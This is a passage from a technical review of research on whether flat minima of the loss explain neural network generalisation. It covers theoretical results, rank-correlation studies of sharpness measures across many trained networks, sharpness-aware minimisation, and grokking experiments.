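These are worst cases, in which the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples. The result for sharpness-aware gradient descent also requires r to be larger than the radius ρ of the flat region. These results rule out a general guarantee that flat minima generalise, but they do not show that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent.

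### Models in which the flattest solutions generalise

Flatness does help in some problems where the answer has a simple structure. One is *matrix recovery*, the task of reconstructing a large table from limited information. Suppose two people rate two films, and three of the four ratings are 1 while the fourth is missing. A simple model gives each person and each film two weights, and predicts a rating as the dot product of the person's weights and the film's. This model can fit the three known ratings perfectly while predicting any value for the fourth.

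If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the lowest trace is 6 when the model predicts 1 for the missing rating, 6.9 when it predicts 0, and 8 when it predicts 2. The flattest solution predicts 1, which is also the only value that gives the table a rank of 1, meaning that each row is a multiple of the other. Flatness favours low-rank tables, so it helps if the true table has low rank.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, describe two earlier theorems. Ding and colleagues (2024) proved that the flattest solutions generalise for two-layer networks with quadratic activations, if the labels are free of noise and come from the same kind of function. Gatmiry and colleagues (2023) proved that the flattest deep linear network recovers the true low-rank matrix exactly, if the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (the restricted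 isometry property).

Vardhan and colleagues extended these results to *multi-index models*, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input. They assume normally distributed inputs, as many training examples as input dimensions, and a two-layer network wide enough to fit every example. The activation must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α, as with ReLU and the square function.

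Finding the flattest version of each network removes the effect of rescaling. For ReLU, the trace of this version is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights, with each unit's input weights scaled to length 1. Units that point in the relevant directions can fit the labels with small output weights. Units that point elsewhere produce outputs almost unrelated to the labels, so they can fit them only with large output weights that cancel one another in complicated ways.

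When all the units point in almost irrelevant directions, the trace is provably at least about √n times the lowest possible value for ReLU, ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, and rescaling cannot remove it.

The proof that all the flattest networks generalise uses stronger assumptions. The labels must be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in the input space, plus very little noise, and the network must be able to approximate this sum very closely. The permitted standard deviation of the noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units and n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples and 20,000 units, that is about 0.00007, up to a constant factor, and few real datasets have so little label noise.

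In experiments with 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, Vardhan and colleagues fixed the input weights and solved for the flattest output weights. When the label was a sum over five directions, the flattest networks generalised for every activation function they tried, but when it depended on a single direction, the flattest ReLU networks did not generalise. The link between flatness and generalisation also disappeared for a label function that a two-layer network cannot approximate.

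These theorems do not contradict the two counterexamples, which use inputs or examples with a few discrete values. The memorising network works only if each training input is a corner of the region that the inputs span, and the convex counterexample requires a coordinate that is off in every training example. Vardhan and colleagues point out that neither condition is likely with normally distributed inputs and as many examples as dimensions. However, their theorems cover only the flattest networks and do not show that any training method finds them.

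### Different measures favour different predictors

The flattest solution in the film example has the lowest rank because flatness was measured by the trace. Andriushchenko and colleagues use *diagonal linear networks* to show how a different measure changes which solution is flattest. Such a network predicts Σ βᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is an input and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ.

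They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have been scaled to the same size. At a minimum, the trace of the Hessian is then the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all i, and λmax is the largest of these terms. Both change under rescaling, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used a version of adaptive sharpness that scales the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). Squaring this scale and multiplying it by the matching curvature gives |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ| for both weights. Up to a factor that depends on the size of the perturbation, the two measures become:

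- **Average-case adaptive sharpness:** the sum of the absolute coefficients, Σ|βᵢ|, known as the L1 norm.
- **Worst-case adaptive sharpness:** the largest absolute coefficient.

The two measures can rank the same pair of predictors in opposite orders. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 norm of 1 and a largest coefficient of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have an L1 norm of 2 and a largest coefficient of 0.5. The first predictor has lower average-case sharpness and is a good choice if only a few inputs matter. The second has lower worst-case sharpness and is better if many inputs matter about equally, so neither measure ranks the two correctly for every dataset.

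The assumption about the inputs requires at least as many examples as inputs, which leaves only one predictor that fits the data, so the formulas are only a guide to problems where several predictors fit. To test them, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks with different learning rates and starting weights on data with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. Average-case adaptive sharpness closely matched the L1 norm and had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Worst-case adaptive sharpness could even be negatively correlated with test loss. They could identify the right measure because they knew that few inputs mattered, which nobody knows in advance for a real image or language dataset.

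### Mini-batch training that chooses a sharp solution

A flat solution that generalises well helps only if training finds it. In Xu and colleagues' model, SGD settles where gradient fluctuations are smallest, which can be at a sharp solution when label noise is uneven.

A case with two inputs and two outputs shows why. The network should copy each input to the matching output, but the training labels contain noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the first output and s in the second. Each signal passes through two weights. For the first output, these are 1/p in the first layer and p in the second, and for the second output they are 1/q and q. Any p and q give the right answer. If the inputs have a variance of 1, the trace is

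2(p² + q² + 1/p² + 1/q²)

This is lowest, at 8, when p = q = 1. The average squared length of the gradient for a single example is

(1 + s²)(1/p² + 1/q²) + 2(p² + s²q²)

When s = 1, this is also lowest at p = q = 1, so SGD is biased toward the flattest solution. When s = 10, the noise in the second output penalises a large q, while the factor 1 + s² favours a large p. The lowest value is at p² ≈ 7.1 and q² ≈ 0.71, where the trace is 18.7, more than twice its minimum. At s = 100 the trace is about 146. In very deep networks with two outputs and very uneven noise, the trace is roughly s/4 times its minimum.

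Xu and colleagues also switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent while training a linear network, and the sharpness stopped rising. Full-batch descent has no gradient fluctuations at a minimum, so it does not favour one minimum over another in this way. They suggest that the same mechanism could increase sharpness in language models, where the noise is very uneven because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

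Every minimum in this model computes the same function, so ordinary training with noisy labels can reach a sharp solution that generalises exactly as well as a flat one. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large one might suppress the sharpening.

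## Correlations across many trained models

Most of the retuning experiments recorded accuracy but not sharpness. Other researchers have measured both on hundreds or thousands of networks trained with different settings, to see whether sharper networks do worse on new data. Early results suggested that they do, but later studies of larger networks found that the link often disappears or reverses.

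### Kendall's coefficient

A network with twice the sharpness of another need not have twice the test error. These studies therefore compare rankings, usually with *Kendall's rank correlation coefficient*, τ, which looks at every possible pair of networks. A pair agrees if the sharper network also has the higher test error, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

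Suppose three networks have these results:

| Network | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6% |
| B | 20 | 5% |
| C | 40 | 8% |

C is sharper than A and B and has a higher test error than either, so those two pairs agree. B is sharper than A but has a lower test error, so that pair disagrees. This gives τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The coefficient τ is 1 when the two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs the same way, so a τ of 0.33 means that the sharper network is the worse one in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

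### Thousands of small convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values each of batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, depth, width and dropout (switching off random units during training). Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. For each network, they computed over 40 measures and compared them with the difference between training and test error.

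Each run stopped when the training loss reached about 0.01. If the runs had used a fixed number of epochs instead, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted generalisation. The study left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach the target loss and also generalised better.

A single τ over all the networks can be misleading. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and at random when the depth was the same, would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, Ψ. For each of seven settings, such as batch size, they calculated τ for three networks that differed only in that setting and averaged the result over every combination of the other six. Ψ is the average of the seven results. The same depth-based measure gets a Ψ of 0.11.

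The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four sharpness measures. The last three columns show the average τ when only the named setting changes.

| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ | Batch size | Learning rate | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, scaled by weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Worst-case, with weight norm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.72 | −0.36 |
| Average-case, scaled by weight size | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.22 |
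| Average-case, with weight norm | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| True difference plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The best measure is 1 divided by the largest change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction. This change was found by search. The measure is similar to both Keskar sharpness and adaptive sharpness, and it did about as well on SVHN, with a τ of 0.57 and a Ψ of 0.52.

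For comparison, the last row shows the scores from ranking the networks by the true difference between training and test error plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best sharpness measure has a slightly higher Ψ than this noisy ranking but a much lower τ, so it is better at predicting the effect of one change than at comparing networks that differ in several ways.

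These are good results for sharpness, since many measures based on the size of the weights did much worse, and one well-known bound had a τ of −0.54. But the other three sharpness measures ranked networks the wrong way round when only dropout changed, because more dropout usually improved generalisation while sharpness tended to rise. The study supports a link between sharpness and generalisation, but it does not test the large-batch generalisation gap, because its batch sizes were 32, 64 and 128, all below the 256 that Keskar and colleagues used as their small batch.

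### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a theory by its worst case rather than its average performance across comparisons. A measure that ranks networks correctly in nine kinds of comparison but always wrongly in a tenth is right 90% of the time on average, yet it cannot fully explain generalisation.

They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset, each from ten random starts. They compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting, such as a network with two blocks of layers and the same network with three. Ten runs of each give 100 pairs of networks, and the *sign-error* is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks wrongly. They excluded comparisons in which the difference in test error was too small to distinguish from chance. For width, only 328 of 4,000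 comparisons remained, so a study that includes the others partly scores measures on noise.

Over about 1.6 million rankings, all 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison. Most measures were reliable when the training set size changed but much less so when depth changed, and on CIFAR-10 no measure did much better than chance even on average. On SVHN alone, many measures were right in the great majority of comparisons, although each still had a sign-error of 100% in at least one.

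Rejecting a measure for a single failure among thousands of comparisons is a severe standard. But when Dziugaite and colleagues used each measure to predict the size of the test error, many did better than a constant guess, and the flatness measures were among the more robust. Their flatness measures all used random noise, so they did not test the worst-case measure that had done best for Jiang and colleagues. They also used only one optimiser and did not vary the batch size.

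Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, later found similar failures. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Test error clearly differed across the three datasets, but a PAC-Bayes measure that combines the size of the weights with the amount of noise they tolerate was nearly the same. They also tested the path norm, a measure of weight size that is unaffected by layer rescaling. When they increased the share of wrong training labels, it changed in opposite directions at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001.

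### Transformers and pretrained networks

Jiang and Dziugaite and their colleagues used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to know whether sharpness still predicts generalisation for the larger networks that people now use, and they stated two versions of the claim:

- **The strong hypothesis:** sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would suggest that it might be a cause.
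- **The weak hypothesis:** the networks with the lowest sharpness generalise well, although some sharp networks may do so too.

The strong hypothesis fails if many sharp networks do well, but the weak one fails only if some of the flattest networks do badly.

They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured their sharpness on the same training examples, because otherwise the networks would lie on different loss landscapes. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. They computed it with and without logit normalisation, which removes the effect of a network's confidence. The table shows τ between this measure and the test error.

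| Networks | Test data | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 50 BERT models | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 BERT models | HANS, word overlap | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| ResNet-18 networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

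The 56 networks in the first row are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. They differed in augmentation, weight decay, dropout and the learning rate of a final training stage, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness measured with logit normalisation separated the networks trained with dropout from those without, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Without logit normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

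One measure, average-case adaptive sharpness with logit normalisation, did better on these 56 networks, with a τ between 0.42 and 0.46 depending on the size of the perturbation. But on 54 similar networks that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, its τ was between −0.11 and −0.25.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. The 72 CLIP models were the original and 71 copies trained further on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness correlated only weakly with their error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the sharper models did better. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A small learning rate changes the original model less, so the copy keeps more of what CLIP learned from its much larger dataset, and it also leaves the copy in a sharper region of the loss landscape.

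The 50 BERT models were copies of one language model, each trained on a dataset called MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All had nearly the same error on MNLI, so there was little for sharpness to predict. But their error on one part of HANS, which tests whether models rely on words the two sentences share, ranged from about 45% to 95%. In the main comparison, τ between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on either test.

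### Agreement within groups and disagreement between them

These results might arise because transformers differ from convolutional networks, because large datasets differ from small ones, or because the ImageNet networks had not reached a minimum. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness measures the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers. They varied the learning rate, the augmentation, the use of mixup (training on blends of two images) and the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation, and kept only networks with at most 1% training error.

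Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks clearly had higher test error. Across all the ResNets together, τ was only 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it. An example shows how this can happen:

| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

Within each group, sharper networks always have higher error, so sharpness ranks all six pairs correctly. But every network in the second group is sharper than every network in the first and has a lower error, so sharpness ranks all nine mixed pairs incorrectly, and τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

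Jiang and colleagues left out augmentation, so their study could not reveal this problem. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports a similar pattern in large-scale experiments. Networks trained with weight decay, augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation often ended in sharper minima and could generalise better. If a better training method can produce a sharper minimum, sharpness is not a reliable way to choose between methods.

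The vision transformers did not show a strong positive correlation even within groups. Some had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold. The results also depended heavily on the size of the weight perturbation. For the ResNets without logit normalisation, τ was −0.36 when each weight could change by up to 0.1% of its size, and 0.26 when it could change by up to 0.8%. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness at several perturbation sizes and concluded that neither hypothesis held in any of their settings.

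Higher learning rates correlated with lower adaptive sharpness for both kinds of network, especially within groups. Sharpness therefore helps to predict test error when a high learning rate improves generalisation, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch, but is misleading when a high learning rate harms generalisation, as it did for the CLIP models on unusual images.

### Better measures for transformers

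In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) offer a different explanation for the weak results on transformers. They argue that existing sharpness measures do not account for all the ways of changing a transformer's weights without changing its outputs.

Attention scores in a transformer depend on the weight matrices W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A, and W_K by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves this product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling individual weights, but A can also mix them, for example by turning a row of weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so it perturbs only the first weight before this change and both afterwards. The score can therefore change even though the network's outputs stay the same. Da Silva and colleagues redefine sharpness so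 that all weight settings related in this way count as a single point.

Their objection is a good reason to doubt that the transformer results are final, but it does not explain why sharpness also failed to predict generalisation between groups of ResNets, which have no attention mechanism. New measures keep appearing, and Zhang and colleagues also report a strong correlation between Rényi sharpness and generalisation. Each new measure needs testing on networks that were not used to select it, since the average-case measure worked on 56 vision transformers but failed on 54 others.

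### Sharp minima that generalise but are hard to find

Fan and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset does not find the sharp minima that generalise well because these minima take up too little space. They estimate a minimum's volume from the distance r between the trained weights and the point where the loss reaches a threshold, usually 0.1, along each of 500 random directions. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, so doubling the distance in every direction multiplies the volume by 2ⁿ. Training is far more likely to end in a large region than in a small one. The volumes are rough estimates because the longest distance dominates the average, but the differences between minima were usually large enough to rank them.

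Adding more MNIST examples to the training set and adding some wrongly labelled images both put networks in smaller regions of the small dataset's landscape, but the extra examples improved performance on new images while the wrongly labelled ones worsened it. Sharp minima thus include some very good solutions and many bad ones. Training on a small dataset finds neither because both take up so little volume.

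More data changes which minima are large. The flat minimum that fitted 60 examples does not fit 60,000, so it shrinks or disappears, and a minimum that was relatively small becomes the largest. For image datasets, Fan and colleagues found that the longest distance r falls as a power of the number of training examples. For a simple MNIST network the power was −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data reduces the distance to about 28% of its former value. In a network with 100,000 weights, the volume would shrink by a factor of roughly 10^55,000.

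This pattern did not hold for all problems. On arithmetic modulo 97 and a toy task with spiral-shaped data, training on smaller datasets sometimes found smaller minima than training on larger ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small minima, which together take up a lot of space. They also trained on the arithmetic task for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. The training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose greatly while the volume of the minimum shrank, so the sharper solution generalised better even though the data were the same.

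When the researchers varied the optimiser on a fixed dataset, they again found the usual link, with networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation having larger volumes and modestly higher test accuracy. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what the researchers vary. Smaller volume goes with better accuracy when the extra data are correct, and with worse accuracy when the extra labels are wrong or the batch is larger.

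### Shared causes

A setting such as the batch size can change both sharpness and test error, so even a τ of 1 would not show that one affects the other. Ψ has the same weakness, because it compares networks that differ in one setting, and that setting may change both.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all four could therefore largely be repeating one test instead of running four separate ones. If noise improves generalisation and also leads to flatter minima, sharpness will correlate with test error whichever setting is varied.

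Training settings can affect both sharpness and generalisation, so Jiang and colleagues held up to two of the seven settings fixed and calculated how much knowing which of two networks is sharper tells you about which generalises worse, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best sharpness measure scored 0.054, against less than 0.001 for a random measure. Dziugaite and colleagues note that at least five settings still vary and can affect both sharpness and generalisation. Fixing all seven does not help, because the test then has no differences left to explain and every measure scores zero.

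Networks that differ only in their random seed avoid the problem, because they all have the same settings. Sharpness did not predict errors among the BERT models, which are one such group. In another, Fan and colleagues' set of 50 networks with different starting weights, the link between sharpness and generalisation was noisy. Random seeds may change sharpness too little for an effect to show, so these results are only weak evidence against a causal role.

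The flattest ImageNet transformers often did not generalise well, so low sharpness is not enough on its own to make a network generalise. Sharpness could still be one of several causes, and augmentation or a larger dataset could outweigh its effect.

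## Experiments that change sharpness and measure test accuracy

One training setting can raise both sharpness and test error, so the two can be correlated even if sharpness does not harm generalisation. A stronger test is to train the same network on the same data in two ways, one of which gives a flatter solution, and compare test accuracy. If sharpness itself harms generalisation, the flatter network should usually have higher test accuracy, whichever method flattened it.

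Experimenters can change sharpness only by altering the learning rate, the loss or the update rule, and each of these also changes the trained network in other ways. A gain in accuracy may therefore come from a side effect. If accuracy does not improve, a harmful side effect may have cancelled a real benefit of flatness. This explanation becomes less plausible when several unrelated methods flatten the solution without improving accuracy.

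### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues designed SAM to find weights w that have low training loss throughout their neighbourhood. Ideally, each update would reduce the highest loss within a distance ρ of w. Searching for that highest point takes too long, so SAM estimates it with one uphill step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.
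3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to w and subtract η times the gradient from step 3.

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² illustrates one step of sharpness-aware minimisation, starting at a = 2 and b = 0.55 with uphill step length ρ = 0.1 and learning rate η = 0.1. The gradient at the start is (0.055, 0.2), and the uphill step leads to about (2.027, 0.646). The gradient there is about (0.200, 0.628), and applying it to the original weights gives a = 1.980 and b = 0.487. Ordinary gradient descent would give a = 1.995 and b = 0.530.

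The flattest positive minimum of this loss is a = b = 1. Ordinary gradient descent would lower a² − b² only from 3.698 to 3.697, but SAM lowers it to 3.683. SAM also lowers a² − b² when ab is below 1, so over many updates the weights drift along the valley towards the flattest minimum.

SAM needs two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation. The exact derivative of the estimated highest loss also contains a Hessian term. Foret and colleagues left this term out, and including it reduced accuracy in a first experiment.

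### Accuracy gains from SAM

To compensate for the extra gradients, Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs. They mostly chose ρ by testing a few values. The table shows some of their test errors. AutoAugment is a strong form of data augmentation.

| Network | Data | Error without SAM | Error with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% |
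| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, AutoAugment | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10, 40% of labels randomised | 31.2% | 6.6% |

SAM's gains were smaller for networks that already had strong regularisation. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the test error of a PyramidNet with AutoAugment and an extra regulariser only from 10.6% to 10.3%. But SAM helped in nearly every setting, and it found flatter solutions. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, λmax was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

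Experiments that change sharpness provide the best evidence that it affects generalisation. Foret and colleagues expected flatness to help, so they designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to increase it, and the resulting networks were flatter and more accurate. However, they compared SAM with ordinary training, so its other effects could also explain the gains.

SAM does not always favour the flatter of two minima, as Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*. With ρ = 0.1, the highest loss within distance ρ is 0.5 for a minimum with zero loss and a curvature of 100, and 0.555 for a minimum with a loss of 0.55 and a curvature of 1, so SAM's objective is lower at the sharper minimum.

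Zhuang and colleagues therefore also reduce the difference between the highest nearby loss and the loss at w, which is about ½ρ²λmax near a minimum. They add a small step that raises the loss at w but leaves the highest nearby loss almost unchanged. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained this way was 3.2 points more accurate than with SAM and 5.4 points more accurate than with the optimiser AdamW. This supports a causal role for sharpness, because the extra step targets curvature. But the method also varies ρ along with the learning rate, so the step may not account for the whole gain.

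### Lower top eigenvalues without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed λmax in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. Their main network was VGG-11, a convolutional network, without batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using SGD with no learning-rate schedule, at batch sizes of 100 and 5,000, until it reached 99% training accuracy.

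| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | fell | rose |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | fell | levelled off |
| Larger ρ in SAM, batch of 100 | fell | rose |
| Larger ρ in SAM, batch of 5,000 | fell | fell slightly |
| Batch size and learning rate raised together | fell | about the same |
| Very high dropout | fell | fell |
| Batch normalisation at high learning rates | about the same | rose |

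With batches of 5,000, λmax ended close to 2/η, or about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 40 at 0.05. Kaur and colleagues could therefore lower λmax by raising the learning rate, but beyond a certain point this no longer improved test accuracy. They also tried batches of 200, 500 and 50,000, and found that the benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as the batch grew, even though raising the rate still lowered λmax.

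The small-batch networks were flatter overall, but some had about the same λmax as large-batch networks and were still much more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that flatness matters only once λmax is low enough.

The SAM results held at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05, and for a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation. However, a larger ρ improved accuracy at both batch sizes in a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, though Kaur and colleagues ran each of these settings only once. SAM can therefore improve accuracy with large batches, at least in some networks.

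The linear-scaling experiment compared batch sizes of 100, 200 and 500 at learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 respectively, which kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant. Accuracy was approximately the same in all three settings, but λmax was lowest at the highest learning rate. Jastrzębski and colleagues had found that both λmax and accuracy changed with this ratio. Here, accuracy depended on the ratio while λmax also depended on the learning rate itself, which suggests that gradient noise can affect accuracy without acting through λmax.

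The dropout experiment used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. Switching off up to 20% of the units improved accuracy slightly. Higher dropout rates kept lowering λmax, but accuracy eventually fell. This result is weaker evidence against a causal role for sharpness, because a network that loses 70% of its hidden units at each update may struggle to learn for reasons unrelated to curvature.

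Adding batch normalisation changed accuracy a lot but barely changed λmax. The networks with batch normalisation were less accurate than those without it at low learning rates and more accurate at high learning rates.

These experiments show that lowering λmax is not enough to improve test accuracy. Kaur and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other measures of sharpness, such as the trace of the Hessian. Their VGG-11 networks without batch normalisation reached only about 70–80% accuracy, compared with more than 95% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Foret and colleagues, so the results may not carry over to well-tuned training.

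### Grokking and training towards sharp solutions

*Grokking* is delayed generalisation, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones until much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands more updates, when its accuracy on them rises sharply. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network sees some of the sums and must work out the rest. Modulo 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. Because the network fits the training data long before it generalises, researchers can see which of its properties change when it starts to generalise.

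Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of the examples in such a task. They tracked relative flatness, κ, which is higher for sharper solutions. It stayed high while the network was memorising and dropped steeply around the time generalisation began. *Neural collapse*, in which the network's internal representations of each class gather around a single point, began earlier, during memorisation.

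One experiment tested whether sharpness affects test accuracy by subtracting a multiple of κ, a measure of sharpness, from the training loss, which rewards sharp solutions. It used a ResNet-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The reward stayed in place throughout some runs and was removed partway through others.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
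|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, reward kept throughout | about 60% | about 38% |
| Best validation accuracy | about 78% | about 43% |
| κ just before removing the reward | 2,210 | 22,213 |
| κ at the end of training, after removal | 1.9 | 313 |

After the removal, accuracy recovered to its normal level. In a separate experiment, discouraging neural collapse left accuracy unchanged. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation but neural collapse is not. They acknowledge that encouraging flatness does not substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that ordinary SGD already leads to flat minima.

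The reward is a poor test of sharpness because Han and colleagues computed κ as an upper bound that depends on the network's confidence. The bound multiplies the squared size of the last layer's weights by the squared size of its inputs and by 1 − Σp², where the p are the predicted class probabilities. This last factor is 0.9 when a ten-class network gives every class the same probability, and close to 0 when the network is certain. Rewarding a high κ therefore encourages uncertainty, which conflicts with the ordinary loss because that loss rewards confidence in the right answer. Han and colleagues discuss this conflict, which could lower accuracy even if sharpness were harmless.

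Opazo tested the same reward on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions but stored their last layer differently, which made the bound 100 times larger for one. After a single update with the reward, the two networks' predictions differed in all 45 pairs. The reward therefore depends on how a network's weights are stored as well as on what the network computes.

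In longer CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo confirmed that the reward lowers accuracy, by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after he removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings. But three runs memorised the training set without falling ten points behind on the test set, and two fell behind without memorising. These results are good evidence that the reward lowers accuracy, but weak evidence that it causes the delay after memorisation that defines grokking. Opazo leaves open whether flatness is necessary.

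### Flat networks that keep memorising

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, did the opposite, using SAM to flatten networks that were memorising. He trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on 30% of the sums modulo 97 or 113, with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. The table shows some results for the one-layer network on sums modulo 97. They are averages over five runs, except for λmax, which he measured on three.

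| Training | Runs that generalised | Validation accuracy | λmax | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | – |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | – |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 11,169 |
| SAM, ρ = 1, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 2,798 |

Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. The networks trained with SAM alone were by far the flattest. On the relative-flatness measure of Han and colleagues, the network in the second row scored 0.06 and did not generalise, while the sharper network in the last row scored 741 and did.

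Some of this flatness may reflect increasingly confident predictions, because without weight decay nothing stops the weights from growing. Even so, a tiny λmax did not make these networks generalise.

SAM combined with weight decay made generalisation start sooner. The largest speed-up was 3.99-fold, in the setting shown in the table, but for the two-layer networks it was never much more than twofold. Harwani measured speed-ups in epochs, but SAM computes two gradients per update, so a fourfold speed-up saves only about half the computation and a twofold one saves almost none. The speed-up tended to grow with ρ until ρ became too large for a single uphill step to estimate the highest nearby loss. Harwani also found speed-ups on image and text classification, but did not try to separate the effect of weight decay from other causes of generalisation there.

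### A two-layer model of memorising and generalising

Harwani explains these results with a theorem about Wen and colleagues' task, in which each input is a list of d signs and the label is the product of the first two. The theorem compares a memorising network like theirs, which has one unit for each of the n training examples, with a generalising network that has one unit for each combination of the first C signs. In both networks, only one unit is active for each example, and it has activation r and output weight 1/r or −1/r.

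The first of the theorem's three parts is that the two networks are equally flat, as in Wen and colleagues' example. With half the average squared error as the loss, the trace of the Hessian is r² + (d + 1)/r² for both.

Second, the generalising network has smaller weights if there are enough training examples. The sum of the squared weights is

- n[r²(d + (d − 1)²) + 1/r²] for the memorising network
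- 2ᶜ[r²(C + (C − 1)²) + 1/r²] for the generalising network

With d = 30, n = 100, C = 2 and r = 1, these sums are 87,200 and 16. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it strongly favours the generalising network.

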